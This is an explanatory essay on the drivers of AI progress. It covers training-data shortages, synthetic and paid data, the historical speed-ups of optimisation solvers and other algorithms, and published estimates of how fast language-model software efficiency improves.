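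*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that getting the most out of repeated text can take so many sequential training steps that a developer with a deadline can't finish them, however many chips are available. But its largest pool of text had 3 billion tokens, about 1/12,000 of Qwen3's, so the exact limits could be quite different for leading models.

Accidental repetition in training data harms language models. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tested collections in which repeated documents made up a tenth of the tokens. In the worst case at the largest scale, the model did only as well as one trained on clean text with two-thirds of the compute. Repetition did the most damage when a moderately sized set of documents appeared a moderate number of times. A developer who relaxes the filters to get more text could easily end up with a less useful collection.

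Developers could also make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as a 100-fold increase in compute would if text were unlimited, and then progress would level off. At 5x a year, training compute grows 100-fold in less than three years.

Other human data would help for a while. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens of text and its video to 1,350 trillion, which they considered too little to prevent a shortage. Closed social media platforms hold about 1,000 trillion tokens of text in total, and messaging apps hold about the same amount. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but it would violate users' privacy on an enormous scale, and no single company holds it all.

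### Data that models produce

Models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, which is 36.5 trillion a year. But a model trained on its own output may learn little new and may copy its own mistakes. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeated training on such synthetic data made the output more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem. Similarly, Banko and Brill found in 2001 that too much self-labelled text lowered their grammar checker's accuracy.

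Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. A model can propose many solutions to a mathematics problem, and the developer can keep only the correct ones. The solutions that are kept contain new information because the check has separated right answers from wrong ones. Mixtures of human and synthetic data are also common in programming. *Mellum2 Technical Report* found that synthetic code complements code from public repositories, particularly for smaller models.

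Reinforcement learning turns this into a continuous process. A model attempts a task many times in an environment, which is software that lets it act and scores the result, and training makes the successful actions more likely. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes this as a kind of synthetic data generation, in which developers use compute to find good examples. He adds that the model must already have some chance of succeeding, or there will be no good examples to find.

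The environment also has to be repeatable. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a companion essay, Patel uses this to explain why models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary computer programs than to write code. A developer can give a thousand copies of a model the same code repository with the same missing feature, but it can't send a thousand copies through Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would block them. Someone has to build a replica of the site instead. Patel expects AI systems to build such replicas themselves before long. But nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to see which decisions mattered.

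Compute largely determines how much data of this kind a developer can produce. The supply can therefore grow exponentially for as long as compute does, at least in fields where results can be checked easily and reliably. But the growth in data is then partly a result of the growth in compute, so it can't be an independent explanation of progress.

### Paying people for data

Developers also buy data from experts, who demonstrate tasks, write criteria for grading answers or help build environments. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples. Patel estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and he says the industry that supplies them earns billions of dollars a year.

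Other reports give similar amounts. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine investigation that put each leading laboratory's spending on human-made data at roughly $1 billion a year. The news site Transformer reported in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) that AI companies' spending on outside data had risen within two years to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute.

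These budgets are a rough test of the claim that data is the scarcest input. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and they expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Laboratories still spend more on compute. The gap is smaller than it looks, though, because companies use some of that compute to generate their own data. Transformer mentions guesses of about 20%, which would add billions of dollars to each company's real spending on data.

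Developers can pay experts for examples that the web lacks, but they cannot buy text on the scale of the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Growth in paid work also depends on finding suitable people. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading laboratories, told Transformer that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire", referring to specialists who test systems by attacking them. He also said that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

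### Learning from use

Every time someone uses an AI system for real work, the developer could learn what people want and where the system fails. Patel estimates that laboratories use 30% to 50% of their compute to serve users, and he complains that this does almost nothing to improve the models. Records of use could grow very quickly, because they grow with both the number of users and the length of the tasks people hand over.

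Patel argues that a model can keep what it learns in one job only if training changes its parameters. One technical obstacle, in Patel's view, is that current methods need many repeated examples to do that, while a real job happens once.

The other obstacle is that customers may refuse to let AI companies train on their data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to do so. A firm's private knowledge is often its main advantage, which it would lose if competitors could buy a model trained on that knowledge. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay firms more than the advantage is worth, or train a separate version of the model for each firm's exclusive use. It expects one of these to work in competitive industries, because firms that refuse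 would fall behind those that agree. However, separate versions would learn more slowly, because no single model would learn from all the firms' data.

### Do models learn too little from their data?

Patel's larger claim is that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that their sample efficiency, meaning how well they learn from a given amount of data, has not clearly improved. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, which he puts at close to a million times as many. The ratio is about 180,000 for Qwen3, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

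Patel answers several objections to the comparison:

- Evolution might count as a person's earlier training. But the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, most of which doesn't code for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution supplied a good way of learning, and that people still have to learn nearly everything else during their lives.
- People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Yet people who are born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as others, so most of this extra data can't be essential.
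- Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain may have more connections than any model has parameters. But by Patel's calculation from the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data than a well-balanced one. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication, the factor is about seven.

The last reply is persuasive for models that follow the formula, and it suggests that people learn differently. But the comparison is still weak evidence of what has driven progress so far. On that question, Patel points out that freely available models trail the best private ones by only about four months. He argues that competitors can train on the outputs of a rival's model but can't see its training tricks, so their quick catch-up suggests that data matters more than the tricks do.

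This evidence is weak. Distillation copies what a model can do, whatever made it capable. If a laboratory invented a much better training method, its rivals could still learn from the resulting model's answers. Researchers also publish methods and move between companies. Experiments that retrain models with old and new data separate the two causes more directly.

Patel also accepts that AI can be useful despite poor sample efficiency. A company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions, so it can afford to train on far more examples than any person could study. The harder cases are tasks for which few examples exist.

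### How much a shortage could slow AI research

The sharpest disagreement in 2026 was over a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without many more chips. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow this process but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. It considers three kinds of shortage: too few examples, examples that aren't good enough, and no examples of some skill.

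Forethought argues that software progress doesn't need a growing supply of examples, because it means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. It also points out that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. The point about experiments seems right, but the first argument goes too far, because the usual measure of software progress counts only compute. A method can save compute while using as much data as before, or more. Forethought says it is unclear how much sample efficiency in training has improved, and Villalobos and colleagues didn't know what share of past efficiency gains came from using less data.

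Forethought accepts that improving data quality may get harder. So far, developers have done this by filtering human text and hiring better experts. Once AI systems outperform the experts, the systems will have to construct better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. AI systems will also have trouble learning new research methods that lack examples. Current models understand the Transformer partly from millions of human-written explanations and programs, which won't exist for a method that an AI system has just invented.

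Forethought expects both problems to make every step harder by about the same factor, so progress would still accelerate. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If a shortage of good data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. But if the shortage multiplies the first time by 1.5, the second by 3 and the third by 6, each improvement takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth. Forethought's best evidence for a mild effect is that data in many fields has already approached the level of the best human experts, and progress there may not have slowed. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

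Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects much longer delays. He told Transformer that running a laboratory takes many skills nobody has written down, such as judging which experiments are worth doing or managing a huge computing cluster. Even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he thinks gathering enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and researchers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years.

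Forethought answers this kind of objection by arguing that future systems won't need so much data. If AI researchers find a way for systems to learn as efficiently as people do, a thousand people recording their work for four months would provide some 300 years of experience in a job. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible. A good way of learning should also carry over to new fields, as the method behind DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero worked for both chess and Go. But Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at inventing fundamentally new approaches, and sample efficiency has no established trend from which to predict when such an approach will arrive.

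The two sides agree that data shortages matter before AI research is fully automated. Forethought says these shortages already reduce the benefit of training on more web text and could significantly delay that automation. It also says that a lack of good internet text was one factor slowing progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it, so the overall pace held up. The shortage thus pushed developers towards another kind of data.

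### Which data still grows exponentially

| Kind of data | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that devices create or copy | About 25% a year, forecast to 2029 | 3 years |
| Public text written by people | 0% to 10% a year | At least 7 years |
| Text used to train prominent models | About 2.5x a year from 2020 to 2025 | 9 months |
| Synthetic data and attempts in environments | Can grow with compute where answers are easy to check | Not measured |
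| Paid expert work | Spending has risen to billions of dollars a year | Not measured |
| Records of AI use | Grow with use, but developers may not be able to train on them | Not measured |

The fastest growth measured was in the text used for training. It came from developers using more of an existing stock, so it can't continue for long once they have used most of it. Human writing grows too slowly to explain exponential progress, and the recordings that grow exponentially are mostly useless for training. Synthetic data is the most likely to keep growing exponentially, because developers can make more of it whenever they have more compute. Developers can pay for more expert work as their budgets grow, but only until they run out of experts. Records of use will matter much more if models become able to learn from a single example.

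## The record of algorithms outside machine learning

Programs that sort lists or plan factory production don't learn from training data, yet people have been making them faster since the 1940s. Their history is much longer than that of language models, and it suggests how quickly software can improve through better methods alone.

### The 43,000-fold speed-up

An often quoted example comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST). Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization, looked at a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. PCAST attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. Over 15 years, that is 1.6x a year for processors and 2.0x a year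 for algorithms.

Grötschel's problem was a linear program. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest production schedule, when every cost and limit is proportional to the quantities involved. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open, which usually makes a problem much harder. Companies use commercial programs called solvers for both.

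The 43,000-fold speedup is for a single problem, so it doesn't show how fast solvers improved in general. Grace (2013) noted in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the example was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups".

### Old and new solvers on the same machine

A better way to separate software gains from hardware gains is to run old and new programs on the same computer. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports such gains for CPLEX, a commercial solver Bixby had helped to develop. Between 1988 and 2004, its algorithms for linear programs became about 3,300 times faster, while computers became about 1,600 times faster.

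That growth began and ended abruptly. In the mid-1980s, most people in the field thought linear programming software had matured, because its main algorithm was almost 40 years old. A new method published in 1984 revived interest in the subject. After 2004, the standard algorithms almost stopped improving.

Bixby ran 12 versions of the solver CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on 1,892 real-world mixed-integer programs. He multiplied together the average speed-ups of each version over the one before, which gave a total speed-up of more than 29,000x. The 1998 version alone was over ten times faster than its predecessor, because its developers had added many of the ideas that mathematicians had published over the previous 30 years. Working through that backlog was a one-time gain, but solvers kept improving, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate of 780,000x for 1991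 to 2015.

The real speed-up may be much smaller. Koch, Berthold and colleagues report in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) that Andrea Lodi compared the oldest and newest of the same CPLEX versions directly and found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. Each of Bixby's comparisons left out the problems that neither version could solve in time, so he multiplied averages taken over different sets of problems, and the product isn't the speed-up on any one set. But 68 is probably too low. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the limit of 30,000 seconds, and a time limit hides how much longer an old solver would have needed. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) makes the same point about Bixby's test, and adds that Bixby had an incentive to show large gains because he was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells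 solvers.

Koch and colleagues measured hardware and software separately. They ran the same old code on a processor from around 2001 and on a modern one, which was about 20 times faster. They also ran solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the modern machine. For every problem, they used the fastest solver from each period. The newer solvers were about 9 times faster on linear programs and 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs.

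| Comparison | Period | Gain from algorithms | Gain per year | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel, one linear program | 1988–2003 | 43,000x | 2.0x | 1,000x |
| Bixby, linear programs | 1988–2004 | 3,300x | 1.7x | 1,600x |
| Bixby, mixed-integer programs | 1991–2007 | Over 29,000x | 1.9x | Same machines |
| Koch and colleagues, linear programs | 2001–2020 | 9x | 1.12x | 20x |
| Koch and colleagues, mixed-integer programs | 2001–2020 | 50x | 1.22x | 20x |

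Part of the factor of 50 still depends on newer hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once, while the old mixed-integer solvers could use only one.

The factor of 50 also leaves out the most impressive gains, because it covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in a standard collection, the old solvers failed on 149, which the new ones solved in an average of 104 seconds. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so any estimate of the overall speed-up depends on the time limit. Koch and colleagues get 37x if they stop the old solvers after an hour and count each failure as taking an hour, and 335x if they use a limit of a day. They therefore report the 50x and the number of newly solvable problems separately.

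They also found that each new idea helps with a smaller share of problems than earlier ones, although every release still brought significant improvements. In 2020 none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use these chips increasingly well for linear programs.

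### Six domains

Grace looked for similar records in other fields, collected whatever results were easy to find, such as competition scores and rating lists, and subtracted a rough estimate of what hardware had contributed.

| Domain | Progress up to 2013 | Role of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5–15% a year in competitions | Held fixed |
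| Game playing | Chess: about 50 rating points a year. Go: about one handicap stone a year | About half of the progress, with much uncertainty |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by about 5.5 digits a year | Unclear; computing time rose about 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Some mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed each year | Held fixed |
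| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Not separated |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Speed-ups multiply, so it makes sense to count them in doublings. By that count, algorithms contributed roughly five to ten doublings for every ten from hardware. The research group AI Impacts repeats the estimate in *Trends in algorithmic progress*, but with "low confidence".

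A later experiment on satisfiability had a similar result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so better algorithms had helped about as much as better hardware over those twenty years.

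The chess record also shows how much the choice of unit matters. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale for four decades, which is linear growth, even though computers were improving exponentially. But each 50-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.33, so the growth is exponential when measured in odds.

### Why the size of the problem matters

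Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied algorithms more systematically in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, first listing 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, then searching more than 1,100 research papers for improvements. A family is all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted the operations an algorithm needs in the worst case instead of timing programs, so hardware doesn't affect their measure.

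That count depends on the size of the problem, n. Sorting a list by comparing every item with every other takes on the order of n² operations. Switching to merge sort, which repeatedly splits the list in half, reduces this to the order of n log₂ n.

| Items in the list | n² | n log₂ n | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 33 | 3x |
| 1,000 | 1 million | About 10,000 | 100x |
| 1 million | 10¹² | 2 × 10⁷ | 50,000x |
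| 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 33 million x |

At a billion operations a second, sorting a billion items would take about 32 years with the slower method and 30 seconds with merge sort. With ten items, nobody would notice the difference. The speed-up grows as people sort longer lists, even if nobody invents a better algorithm. Growing data can therefore make software progress look faster by making the same improvement more valuable.

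Sherry and Thompson calculated average yearly improvements at three sizes and compared them with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only for problems with more than about a trillion items. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Some of these improved so much because the first algorithm needed exponentially more operations as the number of items grew, and a later one didn't.

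These yearly rates make progress look much steadier than it was. The maximum subarray problem is to find the stretch of a list of n numbers with the largest sum. The first algorithm, from 1977, took n³ operations, and by 1982 another took only n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold improvement, compared with about 30,000-fold for hardware over 30 years, according to the Computing Community Consortium (2024). Spread over the years from 1977 to 2019, the improvement comes to 1.9x a year. But all of it happened in the first five years, and no further improvement of this kind is possible, because any algorithm has to read all n numbers.

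Counting operations could be misleading if newer algorithms had a large fixed overhead. Sherry and Thompson checked this for the 65% of families where they could reconstruct the exact number of steps, and found that the overhead made almost no difference. They also found that researchers improved 34% of the families known at the time in the 1970s, and a smaller share in later decades. Progress may have slowed because many algorithms were already as good as possible, or because the easy improvements had run out.

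### Selection

The estimates tend to fall as researchers choose their examples more systematically. Grötschel's single problem suggests that algorithms improved faster than hardware, while the textbook survey suggests that most didn't, at least for problems of ordinary size. Sherry and Thompson criticise PCAST for basing its claim that algorithms had beaten Moore's law "in many areas" on "just a single example", linear solvers.

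Grace found the same effect within one field. Satisfiability solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions, but much faster in surveys that used problems chosen afterwards. The physics examples came from a report written to argue for more funding for large simulations. People also tend to improve what they measure, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that developers had tuned the newer solvers on some of the test problems. The textbook survey avoids some of this bias, but a problem still had to be important enough to appear in a textbook.

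### Slow progress and hard limits

Compilers, the programs that translate code people write into instructions for a processor, are the standard example of slow progress. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, half in jest, that better compilers double the speed of programs only every 18 years. He assumed that switching on all of a modern compiler's optimizations makes a typical program about four times faster, and that people had been working on them for about 36 years. Two doublings in 36 years is about 4% a year, compared with roughly 60% a year for hardware at the time. The estimate is rough, and two data points can't show that the growth was exponential. But Koch and colleagues also found that compilers seemed to have little effect on the speed of solvers.

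Mathematicians can prove that some algorithms can't be improved much further. A sorting method that works by comparing items needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, because n items can be in n! different orders and each comparison has only two possible outcomes. For a billion items, that is about 28.5 billion comparisons. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, never needs more than about 29 billion, so research since then could have reduced the worst case by at most 2%.

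In November 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model proved a similar limit for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and 2.37 by 2024, and many hoped it would eventually approach 2. The new proof shows that any exact method that adds, subtracts and multiplies but never divides needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications. OpenAI formalized this result in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the paper extends the limit to methods that also divide. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI had published methods in October whose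 exponents come arbitrarily close to 9/4. Together, the two results set the limit on the exponent at exactly 2.25.

For grids with 10,000 rows, the ordinary method takes 10¹² multiplications. An exact method that doesn't divide needs at least 5 × 10⁸, so it can reduce the number by at most a factor of 2,000, or only about 11 doublings. In practice the gain would be smaller. When Sherry and Thompson wrote, nobody had used the fastest known methods, because their fixed overhead was too large.

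These limits apply only to the exact problem in the proof. Counting sort, for example, doesn't compare items and can sort whole numbers from a limited range in about 4n steps. A long period without progress is also poor evidence of a limit, since linear programming went through one and then improved after the mid-1980s.

### How much carries over to machine learning

Solvers became at least dozens of times faster without any training data, so rapid software progress doesn't require growing data. But their speedup doesn't show what has driven progress in machine learning, where data is an input.

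*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that solver progress looks smooth partly because researchers average over many problems. Progress on any single problem often came in jumps. A language model's loss is also an average, taken over many kinds of text, so a steady decline could consist of many separate jumps. The decline would then continue only as long as researchers kept finding new ideas, and the history of solvers doesn't guarantee that they will.

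Progress in algorithms may also depend on progress in hardware. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to explore on existing computers. Bixby's history partly supports this. Computers introduced around 1970 let researchers try ideas that had been unworkable on earlier machines, and when chips later gained more cores, algorithms that could use many cores at once began to outperform the others. Comparing old and new programs on the same machine can't detect this effect, because the comparison counts the whole gain as software progress even if nobody could have developed the new program on the old hardware. If machine learning works the same way, its software would improve more slowly once developers stopped adding compute.

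The proven limits have little direct bearing on training. They concern problems with exact answers, and Sherry and Thompson left out approximate methods. A developer who wants a model with a certain loss can look for a design that needs fewer or smaller matrix multiplications instead of a faster way to multiply matrices. Gains in training may well depend on problem size too, since some improvements to neural networks save more compute at larger scales.

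Past rates of progress can also be a poor guide to future ones. In 2013 machine learning was one of the slower fields in Grace's survey. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that software for vision and language tended to plateau well below human ability, after which further improvement was usually "extremely difficult and extremely slow". By 2017, AI Impacts had added a note to its summary of the survey that progress in machine learning seemed to have sped up since.

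## Rates of progress estimated from published AI models

Researchers could compare old and new solvers by running both on the same computer, but retraining old AI models at today's scale would be very expensive. Most estimates of AI software progress therefore rely on records of existing models. Researchers need each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its capability.

One method tracks the least compute used to reach a fixed level of capability. The researcher chooses a level, finds the first model that reached it, and then looks for later models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The researcher plots these models' compute on a log scale against their dates and draws a line through the points. The line falls over time, and its slope is the rate of progress.

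The other method uses every model, not only the record-setters. The researcher writes a formula that predicts performance from compute and date, adjusts its constants until it matches the data, and calculates how much less compute a later model would need to reach the same performance.

### Early estimates for images and text

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* applied the first method to AlexNet, the best image-recognition network of 2012. By 2019, developers could match its accuracy on ImageNet with 1/44 of the compute. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7x a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

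That rate depends heavily on the choice of AlexNet as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that an easier or harder target could change the rate by a factor of about ten. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so better methods seem to save far more compute when the target is hard.

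Erdil and Besiroglu used the second method instead, fitting a formula to the ImageNet results of many published networks. They estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Equivalently, the compute needed fell 2.5x a year, with a range from 1.4x to 8x. They could not reliably estimate all the formula's constants from the data alone, so they added assumptions about which values were plausible.

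*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did the same for text, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their losses on standard collections such as Wikipedia articles. Its estimate of about 3x a year is still the most cited.

### The exponential is an assumption

The 2024 study started from the scaling law that gives loss as a function of parameters N and training tokens D. It then replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar year Y:

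N_eff = N · e^(p(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(q(Y − Y₀))

L = E + A/N_effᵃ + B/D_effᵇ

Y₀ is a reference year, and p and q are the yearly rates at which software improvements increase the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data. If q is 0.5, a model trained on 1 trillion tokens two years after the reference year does as well as a model from the reference year would have done on 2.7 trillion (e^(0.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7).

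Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(p+q) a year and doubles every ln 2/(p + q) years. The fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, so p + q is about 0.99 and effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Because p and q are constants, software improves by the same factor every year under this formula, whatever the data look like. Fitting the formula to data can estimate the size of that factor, but it can't show that progress is exponential. Suppose that software did not improve for five years, suddenly became 1,000 times more efficient, and then did not improve for another five. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements on a log scale would still show steady progress of 2.8x a year.

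The 95% interval for the doubling time ran from 4.5 months (6.3x a year) to 14.3 months (1.8x a year). The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten that predicted best gave a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 90% interval from about 2 months (64x a year) to about 22 months (1.5x a year).

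The central estimates, extended over 2014 to 2023, imply that better software improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. No pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. According to the study, its results are not compelling evidence that a tiny model built with all the modern methods could match a huge old one.

### How much of the improvement came from data

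By the same fit, larger models account for 49% of the improvement in predictions between a 2012 recurrent network, an older type of language model, and GPT-3. More training data accounts for 32%, better use of data for 17% and better use of parameters for 2%.

The 17% could come from better training methods or from better text. The study could not separate them, so its estimate of 3x a year includes both. The split between data and parameters is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the efficiency gains to parameters rather than data. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu found that newer methods made better use of compute but had no measurable effect on the use of data.

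### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on a collection of Wikipedia articles doesn't capture what models learn in post-training, so newer studies measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one score, on which the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based. They assumed that

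S = k · log C + s

where S is a model's capability score, C its training compute and s the quality of its software. They first estimated k, the benefit of extra compute, by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same methods and data. They could do this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated s for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x a year.

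The estimate depends on k, which those 12 models don't determine well. Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20x, and the uncertainty across the three families runs from 1x to 50x. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7x to 3.5x. Ho and colleagues expect that to be too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so this method attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

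*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates software progress from time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It treats the time horizon as proportional to effective compute raised to a fixed power, estimated at about 0.454 by comparing large and small models within two families. Roughly, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3x a year, which requires effective compute to grow about 14x a year. If actual training compute grows 4x a year, software has to supply the remaining factor of about 3.5.

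Their estimate is indeed 3.5x a year, but the 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x. Small errors in the power greatly change the estimated rate. In the rough calculation above, a power of 0.4 would give nearly 5x a year and 0.5 would give 2.7x.

Scher (2025) used the first method again in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model.

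| Minimum score | Record-setting models | Period | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5x |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1x |

The median over all his thresholds was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the thresholds he trusted was 57x, which he rounded to 60x for the title. His overall judgement was 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

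A commenter objected that a method can't be reliable if its results range from about 1.2x to more than 19,000x a year across different versions of the analysis. The commenter blamed the range on two models that had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Scher removed both, which lowered the weighted average to 44x and left the median at 16x, and the commenter withdrew that part of the objection. Their forecasts for the following year on this measure were also similar, at 20x and about 13x, although the commenter thought the measure exaggerates real progress.

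Scher measured what he calls "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much better software improves the most capable models at a given level of compute. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's outputs. The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting when small companies will match today's best systems. Forecasting what the largest companies will build next requires the frontier rate, and using 60x instead would probably exaggerate their progress badly.

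In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability developers fit into a model of a given size. For each of 29 openly available models, they calculated how many parameters a reference model would need to match it, and divided this by the model's own parameter count. The best ratio doubled every 3.3 months, or grew about 13x a year. But they always assume the reference model is trained on a trillion tokens. A developer who trains a small model on ten trillion tokens gets a higher ratio without a better method, and uses more compute. The 13x is therefore a rate for model size and can't be compared directly with rates for training compute.

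### The range of estimates

Epoch AI's survey of this work, published in February 2026, found error bars ranging from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the survey and had also worked on the 2024 study and the ECI study, guessed that software progress was around 10x a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He said this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Capability measure | Rate per year | Interval |
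|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Matching AlexNet | 1.7x | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy | 2.5x | 1.4x to 8x (95%) |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5x | 2x to 37x (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x across model families |
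| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16x or 57x | 2x to 200x (80%), around a judgement of 20x |
| Epoch AI survey | Author's judgement | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) |

Nearly all of these rates are faster than Moore's law, which is 1.4x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam, a gain that Epoch AI translates into 2x to 5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as guessing a similar rate of about 4x in 2025.

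The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their data. Scher, Whitfill and colleagues, and Epoch AI's own researchers all used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, so errors in those estimates would affect all their results. Scher found that mistaken entries for two models had raised an early version of his result to 200x.

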